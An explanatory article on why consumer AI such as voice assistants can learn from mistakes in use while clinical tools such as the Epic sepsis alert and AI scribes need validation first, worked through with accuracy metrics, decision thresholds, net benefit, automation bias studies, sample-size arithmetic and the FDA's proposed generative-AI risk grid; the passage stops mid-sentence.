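# Why consumer AI can learn from its mistakes in use and clinical AI must be validated first

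## Finding an AI system's mistakes before release and after it

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems find mistakes in two ways. They can test a finished system before release, on cases they did not use to build it, to see whether it works well enough for its intended use (validation). Or they can put it into real use (deployment), watch what goes wrong and fix it. Makers of consumer products such as voice assistants rely heavily on finding mistakes during deployment. In medicine, researchers broadly expect validation first, at least for software that influences how doctors treat a patient, though hospitals have not always waited for it. Most of the difference comes from how much a mistake can harm someone and whether anyone notices it.

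### A misheard song and a missed infection

Someone asks Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, to play the band Imagine Dragons. The speech recogniser transcribes this as "play maj and dragons", and Alexa replies that it cannot find the artist. According to Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, some customers then give up, some ask for pop music instead, and some repeat the name more clearly. Those who repeat the name give Amazon a correction within seconds, at no cost to the company. *An Efficient Self-Learning Framework For Interactive Spoken Dialog Systems* (2024) reports that users repeated or rephrased a request in about 15% of voice-assistant interactions.

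Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. Patients who get fluids and antibiotics early die less often, so many hospitals run software that scans each patient's record and warns staff when sepsis looks likely. One such tool is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the electronic medical records company Epic. According to company figures cited in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), 731 hospitals were running its second version in August 2025. The software computes a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen. If the score stays low in a patient who is developing sepsis, the nurse gets no alert, just as with a patient who is recovering well.

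At the University of Michigan, one of the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, 7.2% of hospital stays with sepsis ended in the patient's death, compared with 0.3% of other stays. These rates reflect the danger of sepsis, not the effect of missed alerts. When the alert misses a case, a doctor may well still spot the infection. But if the doctor misses it too, the patient loses important hours of treatment.

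Visar Berisha and Julie Liss, who study speech and machine learning at Arizona State University, compared consumer and clinical AI in a 2022 *Scientific American* article, *AI in Medicine Is Overhyped*. They wrote that people accept the limits of Siri and Alexa, and either adapt how they speak until they get the right answer or give up, because a misunderstood request usually does little harm. Mistakes by models that support clinical decisions "can mean life or death", so doctors and developers need to know how well those models work before deploying them. This argument is based on how severe the mistakes are, but how visible they are probably matters about as much. A severe mistake that everyone sees at the time at least gets counted, whereas a missed case of sepsis may never be recorded as a miss.

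### What testing and watching each require

Testing before release works to the extent that the test cases resemble real use. Developers have to keep the test cases separate from the data they build the system with, or the measured accuracy will be too high. They also have to choose cases that represent real use, which is harder. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) describes an algorithm that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It detected 87% of cases of the disease in validation, but only 60% to 80% in public-health settings in northern India. At its worst, it correctly cleared only 14% of the people who did not have the disease, partly because the cameras took poorer pictures than those in the validation set.

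The sepsis alert varies in the same way between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 in Michigan and at 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. With thresholds chosen this way, 13% of the Michigan patients who triggered an alert had sepsis, compared with 26% at Oregon Health & Science University. A good result at one hospital is therefore fairly weak evidence about another. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count has come back yet, so the researchers left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. In Michigan, this excluded 30% of the sepsis cases from the published accuracy figures.

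Finding mistakes by watching a system in use works only if someone notices and reports them soon, and if the person affected can survive and undo them. The misheard band name meets these conditions because the user hears the error at once, says "stop" or tries again, and loses only a few seconds. The missed sepsis case may fail all of them. No alert appears on the screen to reveal the error, hours may pass before anyone recognises the illness, and later treatment cannot always repair the damage.

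False alarms are a partial exception because staff can see them. A nurse who answers an alert and finds no sign of infection learns that the alert was probably false, and the patient has probably come to no harm. But people stop answering, and developers can learn little from users who ignore the alerts. According to Mirugwe, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

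Testing before release does not find every mistake either. Angus, Khera and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, the report of a meeting convened by the medical journal JAMA, that nobody can fully evaluate a tool's effects on health until it is in use, because those effects depend on how the software presents its output, how staff have trained with it and what else is happening in the ward. Clinical tools therefore need monitoring in use as well as testing, and the practical dispute is over how much testing has to come first.

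### Counting mistakes in 1,000 patients

"Accurate" can mean several things, and an example with real numbers shows how they differ. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) examined 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area during which the second version of the Epic model computed its scores but did not show them to the clinical teams. The table scales their results to 1,000 patients, counting each stay as one patient and any score of 25 or more as an alert.

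| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 20 caught | 13 missed | 33 |
| No sepsis | 120 false alarms | 847 correctly quiet | 967 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, here 20 of 33 (62% before the counts were rounded). Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool does not flag, here 847 of 967, or 87.6%. Even with that specificity, false alarms (alerts for people without the condition) outnumber true ones by six to one, because patients without sepsis outnumber patients with it by about 29 to one.

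The table also shows why a single accuracy figure misleads. The model is right about 867 patients in 1,000. Software that never raised an alert would be right about 967, but it would miss all 33 patients it should have flagged.

A hospital can lower the threshold to catch more of the 13 missed patients, but this also causes more false alarms. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect. Discrimination is how well the model, across all thresholds, ranks people who will have the outcome above those who will not. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

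Tuttle and colleagues got an AUC of 0.86 when they took one score per stay. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which a nurse on the ward could not have picked out without knowing when the sepsis would begin. When they instead checked at each hour of a stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop at hospitals that had tuned the model to their own patients, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.75–0.85 with a 12-hour window. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but both teams found that the model scored higher when the test was less like the way staff receive alerts.

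The first version of the model had performed worse. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it, and its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 in the outside evaluations that Tuttle and colleagues cite. More than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025.

Calibration is a separate property that describes how well predicted risks match observed frequencies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives the example in its glossary of AI terms of a well-calibrated breast cancer model. Of 100 patients to whom the model gives a 20% probability of cancer, about 20 have it. A model can rank patients well and still get the risks badly wrong. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, show this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian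 tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would change neither the ranking nor the AUC, which was 0.91 in their data. Yet a woman with a 90% chance of cancer would appear to have a 0.9% chance, and a surgeon who trusted that number would choose the smaller operation. They add that no AUC is high enough to make a model "useful" by itself, since the AUC doesn't account for the consequences of misses and false alarms.

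### Labels, feedback loops, drift and trials

All these measures compare the system's output with a label, the recorded true answer for a case. When someone repeats a song request, the second attempt is almost a label for the first, but researchers have to construct a label for sepsis. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis if their organ function worsened around the time that clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics, so they did not count patients with sepsis who received neither a culture nor antibiotics. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that one model's discrimination and warning time both varied substantially with the definition of sepsis.

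In a feedback loop, a system's outputs change what happens, and the results become data used to evaluate or retrain the system. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the label, so the alert can look correct partly because it prompted them. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk and point out that sepsis rates at their hospitals stayed in line with past rates after the new version arrived. That is only moderately reassuring, because the old version was already raising alerts during the earlier period.

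Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives, which can worsen its performance even if the software stays the same. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* names the sudden change in the mix of patients as a possible cause.

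A randomised trial assigns patients, clinicians or clinics at random to care with or without an AI tool and compares outcomes. It can show whether the tool improves patients' outcomes, which measures of accuracy cannot. Angus and colleagues note that few AI tools have been tested this way.

### One technology, several uses

"Consumer" and "clinical" describe how people use an AI system, so the same kind of software can be either. When a speech recogniser gets a band name wrong, the user is briefly annoyed. Many hospitals use this technology, including OpenAI's Whisper, to transcribe consultations, according to *Recognizing the Risks of Speech-to-Text in Medicine and Acting on Them*, from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University. In a hospital, a wrongly transcribed drug name could end up in a patient's record.

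Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own, make consumer and clinical AI even harder to separate. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced a set of products for hospitals and wrote that they all ran on its GPT-5.2 models. Software companies were using OpenAI's models to build tools for both scheduling appointments and writing clinical notes. OpenAI also offers health features to the general public, and people on its free plan ask a general-purpose model medical questions, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* describes.

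The stakes can differ between functions of the same product. Angus and colleagues give the example of AI "scribes", which listen to a consultation, draft the notes and the bill, and may also suggest a diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis that a tired doctor accepts may be harder to fix than an awkward sentence in the notes. It therefore makes more sense to decide how much testing is needed for each use than for the model as a whole.

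Anyone answering that question for a given use should first consider the harm a mistake could do, assessing misses and false alarms separately, because that harm determines how much evidence to collect before anyone relies on the output. They should then ask whether the developer could learn from use at all, given who would notice the mistakes and what would happen to people in the meantime. If learning from use would work poorly or be dangerous, the developer has to test the tool before it affects care, and perhaps run a trial once it does. Updates are the last thing to consider, since each new version may behave differently from the one tested.

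## Working out what a mistake would cost

Before an AI system is released, developers and hospitals can roughly estimate the harm from its mistakes if they consider each kind separately. An AI scribe, for example, can invent a statement, get a drug name wrong or leave something out. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, give the example of a note that omits the doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns.

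### Five questions about each kind of mistake

1. How severe is the harm? A misheard song title costs a few seconds. The missing chest-pain instruction may cost nothing, if the patient remembers it, or it may delay treatment for a heart attack.
2. Can anyone undo it? A doctor can correct the note the next day. Nobody can reverse an unnecessary operation.
3. Will someone catch the mistake before it does harm? The doctor who signs a note sees only what it contains and has to remember what else it should contain.
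4. Who bears the harm, and did they choose the risk? People buy a voice assistant and can stop using it. Hospital patients seldom know which software is scoring them, and the managers who set its threshold do not fall ill when it misses a case.
5. How many people does it reach? One vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week, according to Abou Mrad and colleagues, so a flaw in it can affect far more patients than one careless doctor could.

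Abou Mrad and colleagues similarly write that the amount of evidence needed should depend on the plausible harm, the number of patients and decisions affected, the oversight clinicians provide, and how quickly someone can reverse a change. Regulators apply the same reasoning more coarsely in their risk grids.

Four of the five answers combine into one estimate:

expected harm = uses × error rate × chance the error goes uncaught × severity

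Severity here means the average harm from one uncaught error, taking into account whether anyone can repair that harm. Suppose an AI scribe writes a million notes a week and one in 10,000 omits an important safety instruction, making 100 faulty notes. If the doctors who sign them miss half of the omissions, 50 faulty notes remain. If one in 50 of those patients is seriously harmed as a result, the scribe causes one serious harm a week.

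All three rates here are invented, and real estimates are often not much better than guesses. If each could be three times too high or too low, the answer could be anywhere from one serious harm every six months to 27 a week. The calculation is still useful because it shows which numbers to measure. It also assumes that the factors are independent, which they may not be, since a case that confuses the software may well confuse the doctor too.

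Adding up harms of very different sizes can give silly results. If a voice assistant handles 100 million requests and gets 5% wrong, and each error wastes ten seconds, users lose nearly 14,000 hours in total. Few people would consider that comparable to a death. It is safer to total serious, irreversible harms separately from annoyances.

Who bears the harm and whether they chose it affect how much harm is acceptable and to whom the developer has to justify it. These factors do not change the total amount of harm.

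### How likely an illness must be before acting

To choose an alert threshold, a hospital needs to know how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the standard method in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

Let p be the probability that a patient has the illness. Let B be the benefit of acting if the patient is ill, and H the harm of acting if the patient is not. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, define both as differences in outcome. B is how much better an ill patient does with treatment than without it, and H is how much worse a healthy patient does. Acting is worthwhile on average when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

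p × B > (1 − p) × H

The two sides are equal at the treatment threshold, p = H / (H + B). If missing a case of sepsis is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, B is 19 and H is 1, so the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Staff should act on any patient whose risk is above 5%, even though 19 out of 20 patients at that threshold will not have sepsis.

"Acting" can mean anything from sending a nurse to the bedside to giving a powerful drug, so H depends on the action. Doctors can also order a test before deciding, so Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, treats without further tests above the higher one, and tests in between.

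Trial results sometimes provide B and H. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a drug that prevents a tenth of heart attacks but causes a serious side effect, such as a stroke, in 1% of those who take it. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the threshold is a 10% risk of heart attack, because at that risk the drug prevents heart attacks in 1% of patients, the same share that it harms. If the drug instead prevented a fifth of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%.

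Without such data, someone has to ask doctors and patients what they would accept. A urologist might be willing to do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That implies a risk threshold of 10% and treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Vickers and colleagues note that a patient with school-age children may want a lower threshold, and one who dreads invasive procedures may want a higher one. The threshold is therefore partly a value judgement, and a hospital that keeps a vendor's default alert setting lets the vendor make that judgement for every patient there.

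### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, used the threshold to score a whole tool. Their measure, net benefit, counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives after scaling them down by their relative cost:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × p / (1 − p)) / number of patients

Here p is the treatment threshold, and p / (1 − p) equals H / B. At a threshold of 5%, this ratio is 1/19, so the harm of 19 false alarms cancels out the benefit of one caught case.

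Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a tool finds 40 of them while raising 190 false alarms. If 19 false alarms offset the benefit of catching one case, the 190 offset ten. The tool then does as much good as one that catches 30 cases with no false alarms, so its net benefit is 30 / 1,000, or 0.030. Alerting on everyone would catch all 50 cases, but the 950 false alarms would offset all of that benefit. The net benefit would be 0, the same as never alerting.

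Suppose a competing tool raises fewer alerts, finding only 30 of the 50 cases with 38 false alarms. Which tool is better depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

| One missed case is as bad as | Threshold | Tool A (40 caught, 190 false alarms) | Tool B (30 caught, 38 false alarms) | Alert on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 false alarms | 10% | 0.019 | 0.026 | −0.056 |
| 19 false alarms | 5% | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0 |
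| 49 false alarms | 2% | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.031 |

Tool A catches ten more cases than tool B but raises 152 more false alarms, or about 15 for each extra case. A hospital should choose tool A if it considers a miss worse than about 15 false alarms, and tool B otherwise. If it considers a miss as bad as 49 false alarms, checking every patient would be slightly better than using tool B.

The same arithmetic applies to the Boston results for the Epic Sepsis Model, which caught 20 cases and raised 120 false alarms per 1,000 stays. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the model's net benefit is about 0.014. It breaks even at a ratio of six, so a hospital that considered a miss less than six times as bad as a false alarm would do better without it. Tuttle and colleagues' hourly count has 24 false alerts for every true one. At that rate, the tool would do more harm than good at a ratio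 of 19, although a second alert about the same patient probably burdens a nurse less than the first.

The net benefit calculation also assumes that staff act on the alerts, so the result is too high for a hospital where they ignore most of them.

The comparison with acting on everyone matters most where doctors already act on everyone. Urologists routinely offer a biopsy to every man with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker of possible cancer. In Vickers and colleagues' main example, a hypothetical study, using a prediction model at a 10% threshold does as much good as avoiding about 40 biopsies per 100 men without missing any dangerous cancers.

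### Whether a clinician will catch the error

The chance that an error goes uncaught is the hardest factor to estimate in the expected-harm formula. Makers of clinical tools often assume it is small because a doctor makes the final decision. *Clinician in the loop*, a BMJ article by Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), reports that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. It argues that doctors who are already short of time cannot reliably find errors in complex software, and that the policy moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

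In one example, a doctor examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the tool's result may lead to a needless biopsy. Overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and risking a lawsuit if the tool was right. Even a doctor who spots the tool's error therefore has reasons to go along with it.

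Doctors may also fail to spot an AI system's mistake. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions, even against other evidence. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of this bias in 27 radiologists, who rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked with help from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

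These numbers probably overstate the danger in ordinary practice. The AI was simulated and gave wrong advice in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. As Diagnostic Imaging reported, the researchers also did not measure how the radiologists performed without AI, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the help from good advice.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested a commercial AI tool with ten readers from the English breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms unaided and again with the AI six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71% of these unaided and 39% with the AI's output on the screen.

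On another 14 mammograms, the software had flagged something in a woman without cancer. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these women with the AI, up from 21% without it. If they had simply followed the software, they would have done worse with it. They may have become less willing to call women back in the second round, which would also account for part of the fall in cancers found. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately filled nearly half of the test set with the software's errors, so its results can't be used to estimate how many cancers a screening programme would miss.

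The expected-harm formula can underestimate harm when its inputs come from readers working without the software. A developer who knew that unaided readers miss 29% of these cancers might enter 0.29 as the chance that an error goes uncaught. With the software in use, that chance was 0.61, so the harm estimate would be less than half of what it should be.

NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, worked through six fictitious cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Those who received advice with deliberate errors did significantly worse. In a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

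In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians dermatology questions, had each record an answer, and then showed them a language model's answer with its sources. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians who saw no support for the model's answer in the cited sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The gap is large, although the numbers are small and the physicians judged the sources themselves.

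### When review works

Clinicians catch many errors. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes from speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help. In 9.1% of these readings, the pathologist changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one, and in 0.2% the pathologist was misled by a wrong AI answer. The 0.2% figure depends on how often the software erred as well as on how carefully people checked it, but harm from the AI was clearly rare.

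Review seems to work best when the error is visible and the reviewer has the knowledge and material to check it. A reviewer can see a wrong word in a note, and a false alarm on a scan shows them where to look. An omission or a missed cancer gives them nothing specific to check. *For the record* also notes that omissions are harder to find because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent.

Experience helps with false alarms in particular. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans. On scans where the AI falsely marked one, inexperienced readers rated the scan as normal in 7 of 30 readings with the AI and 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers rated the scan as normal in 19 of 30 readings with or without the AI.

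Reviewers also need time. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note, which would add up to an hour and a half a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists time as one of four conditions for effective review, along with knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene.

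Some designs make review more effective. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports an experiment in which 72 physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT's advice, which was wrong in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer, based on the judgements of three other models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

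In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before they open the AI's. This is sensible and takes little effort, but it is not enough on its own. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all committed to an answer first, and many still abandoned a correct answer when the sources looked convincing.

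A hospital should measure how often its own staff catch each kind of error when they review the tool's output. Until it has, it would be safer to assume that staff catch a fair share of visible errors but few omissions.

### Small risks at very large scale

Berisha and Liss argued that consumer mistakes are usually minor, which is plainly true of a single use. But expected harm also grows in proportion to the number of uses. If a consumer product causes serious harm once in a million uses and people use it 100 million times a day, it seriously harms 100 people a day. A hospital tool that scored 100,000 patients a day and seriously harmed one in 10,000 would harm ten. The consumer product would do ten times as much harm, even though each use was 100 times less likely to cause it.

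Benefits also grow with scale, so a large total of harms does not by itself show that a company should withdraw a product. It may still be worth spending a great deal to make the product safer. Halving the risk costs roughly the same whether a product has a thousand users or 100 million, but with 100 million users it would spare 50 people a day.

A one-in-a-million average may also combine very different uses. Suppose that 1% of those 100 million daily uses are medical questions and that all the serious harm comes from them. The risk for someone with a medical question is then one in 10,000, the same as for a patient scored by the hospital tool. The average would be lower only because it includes harmless uses such as playing songs and setting timers. Real rates of harm from health chatbots have to be measured, but a developer can separate medical questions from other uses before then.

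A small test that samples from all uses is unlikely to find such a risk. With 10,000 requests, it would have about a 1% chance of including even one serious harm, compared with about 63% if all the requests were medical questions.

### Averages, rare errors and subgroups

Two tools with the same average accuracy can miss very different numbers of dangerous cases. Abou Mrad and colleagues construct an example with 100 AI-written notes, five of which are unsafe because they omit an emergency instruction. One automated checker passes all 100 notes, so it matches clinicians' judgments on 95 of them but misses all five unsafe notes. Another flags the five unsafe notes and five safe ones, so it also matches clinicians' judgments on 95 notes but misses none of the unsafe ones. If a missed unsafe note is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the first checker has a net benefit of 0 and the second has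 one of about 0.047.

In one evaluation of decision support for pediatricians, AI models graded the system's answers. The models agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale. But when the researchers asked them for a pass or fail instead, the models passed between 89% and 100% of the answers that physicians had rated as unsafe.

Averages can also hide harm to one group of patients. Suppose that, for the tool that found 40 of 50 sepsis cases with 190 false alarms, 100 of the 1,000 patients belong to a group in which sepsis looks unusual. Five of these 100 patients have sepsis, and the tool finds one of them and raises 38 false alarms in the group. Among the other 900 patients, it finds 39 of 45 cases. The overall net benefit is still 0.030, and for the 900 it is 0.034. For the group of 100 it is −0.010, so those patients would be better off if the hospital switched the alerts off for them.

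The hospital would notice this only if it calculated net benefit separately for that group, and five cases of sepsis are too few for a reliable result. Berisha and Liss recommend that developers check whether their data represent the full range of users and of ways a condition can appear. For a small group, they may need to collect many more cases than a random sample of patients would include.

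## Deciding how much evidence to collect before release

Once developers know how much harm a mistake could do, they can work out how rare it has to be and how many test cases would show that. At the rates assumed earlier, the AI scribe that writes a million notes a week would cause one serious harm a week if it left a safety instruction out of one note in 10,000. If the scribe's maker and the hospitals decide that the time it saves could justify this much harm but no more, the maker needs evidence that the omission rate is below 1 in 10,000.

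### When a test finds no failures

Checking 10,000 notes and finding no omissions would not be enough. Even if the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, a sample of that size would contain no omissions 37% of the time. If p is the failure rate, the chance that n cases all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three:

no failures in n cases → failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence

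The 95% means that a tool with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. It does not mean that the tool has a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on how likely the tool was to be safe before the test.

Ruling out an error rate above 1 in 10,000 therefore takes 30,000 cases without an error. A consumer service with a million requests a day handles that many in 43 minutes, while a hospital tool that scores 50 patients a day needs 600 days. Twenty such hospitals could collect the cases in a month, and a developer with access to old records might run the software on 30,000 of them in an afternoon. But results vary between hospitals, as they did for the sepsis alert, and old records cannot show how staff would respond to the tool.

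Someone also has to check each note. If comparing a note with the recording of the consultation took ten minutes, 30,000 notes would take 5,000 hours. Stricter targets quickly become impractical. To limit the harm to one patient a year instead of one a week, the scribe's maker would need about 1.6 million clean notes. It would probably do better to help doctors catch omissions, for example by showing them a list of the safety instructions in the recording.

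A good tool can easily fail a test that allows no failures. A scribe that omitted an instruction once in 20,000 notes would be twice as safe as required, but it would have only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 notes without an omission. The developer can allow for this by planning a larger test that permits some failures. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 cases with one failure and about 63,000 with two. The developer has to choose the size of the test in advance, because anyone who keeps adding cases until the result looks good will pass too many bad tools. If the developer changes the software to fix a failure, the count should strictly start again, since the earlier cases tested a different version.

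Testing the most dangerous situations separately can save a lot of work. Suppose that one in 100 conversations with a health chatbot is about chest pain, and that the developer tests 3,000 such conversations and finds no dangerous answers. The failure rate in chest-pain conversations is then below about 1 in 1,000, so they add less than one dangerous answer per 100,000 conversations overall. A random sample of all conversations would have to include about 300,000 to show the same thing. Separate testing works only if the test conversations resemble what people with chest pain write, and it provides no evidence about dangers the developer did not think of.

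The rule of three doesn't help with common mistakes, such as those of the Epic Sepsis Model, which missed 13 of every 33 sepsis cases in Boston. For these, a study needs enough cases to measure the model's sensitivity precisely. With 100 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and halving the margin takes 400 cases. Since about 3.3% of the Boston stays involved sepsis, 100 cases would take about 3,000 stays. To get the same precision for a group that makes up a tenth of patients, researchers would need about 30,000 randomly chosen stays.

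### Comparing outcomes with and without a tool

To find out whether a tool improves patients' outcomes, researchers usually need a randomised trial. If p₁ is the rate of a bad outcome without the tool and p₂ the rate with it, the number of patients needed in each arm of the trial is about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from a significance level of 5%, which means that if the tool makes no difference, the researchers will wrongly find one 5% of the time. The 0.84 comes from a power of 80%, which means that if the tool lowers the rate from p₁ to p₂, they have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction.

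Suppose a tool lowers deaths from 1.0% to 0.8%, saving one patient in 500. The part of the formula in square brackets is 0.0099 + 0.0079, or 0.0178, and the squared difference is 0.000004. The trial therefore needs about 35,000 patients in each arm, and researchers would expect 350 deaths without the tool and 280 with it. Chance alone typically shifts the difference by about 25 deaths, so the trial would usually detect a gap of 70. In a trial a tenth as large, the expected gap would be seven deaths and the typical chance variation about eight.

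A hospital that enrolled 50 patients a day would take almost four years to enrol 70,000, while a consumer service with a million users a day could enrol that many people in under two hours. Halving the difference a trial is meant to detect roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. To detect a fall in deaths from 1.0% to 0.9%, each arm would need about 148,000 patients.

Researchers can run a smaller trial if they measure something more common than death. A trial with about 1,560 patients in each arm could detect whether a stroke tool reduced the share of patients who wait more than an hour for treatment from 50% to 45%. The case for the tool would then rely on other evidence that faster treatment improves recovery. That evidence is strong for stroke, but for many other conditions the link between a convenient measure and patients' health is much less certain.

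### When more testing is no longer worth the wait

These formulas don't show whether a trial is worth running. The usual 5% significance level and 80% power are conventions, and researchers use them whether the tool might save a few minutes or cause deaths. Under value-of-information analysis, a hospital should keep testing while the expected gain from a better decision exceeds the cost of the test plus the losses from delay.

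Suppose a hospital group is considering an alert that it would replace in five years. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the alert would prevent 20 serious harms a year, and a 30% chance that staff would trust it too much and it would cause 30 a year. Releasing the alert now and leaving it on would prevent 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 5 harms a year on average, or 25 over the five years. The group could instead study the alert first and release it only if the result is favourable.

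| Study before release | Chance of the right answer | Harms prevented over five years, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25 |
| Three months | 80% | 45 |
| One year | 90% | 47 |
| Two years | 97% | 40 |

Even the short study is far better than none, because it would usually stop the group from releasing a harmful alert. The second year of testing makes the decision more reliable, but patients lose more from the wait than they gain. The one-year study leads to only about two fewer harms than the three-month study. If the extra money it costs could prevent three serious harms elsewhere in the hospital, the group should choose the three-month study.

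The result depends heavily on what the group believed at the start. If it were already 99% sure that the alert helps, even unfavourable findings from the one-year study should not change its mind, so the study would only delay a useful tool. Developers tend to be too sure of their own products, so someone else should probably estimate this probability.

Patients who would have benefited from a tool go without it while researchers study it. In the example, delaying a helpful alert by a year leads to 20 serious harms that it could have prevented. Those patients are hard to identify, and they seldom complain because they don't know about the software. Regulators and hospitals are more likely to be blamed for a harmful tool than for a late one, which gives them a reason to wait too long. Studies also cost money before a product earns any. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical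 software through FDA review, warns in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that collecting evidence before release can bankrupt those companies.

On the other hand, a developer gains from an early release and bears only part of the harm if the tool is bad. The table also assumes that the hospital would leave a harmful alert on for the full five years. It could switch the alert off sooner, but hospitals do not reliably do this, as the continued use of the first Epic model showed. And once every patient gets the tool, the hospital has no comparison group to reveal the harm.

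### The FDA's proposed risk grid

Regulators rarely know enough to do this calculation for every product, so they sort products by risk and ask for more evidence about the riskier ones. The FDA divides medical devices into three risk classes. On 18 August 2026, it published a discussion paper describing a more detailed way to sort devices that use generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content.

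*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not guidance. On its page about the paper, the FDA says it is proposing neither a policy change nor a standard of evidence for future applications. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. The paper covers only software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, and it does not settle which generative AI tools meet that definition.

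The FDA suggests placing each function of a device on a grid with two axes. One axis describes how independently the software acts, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions along it:

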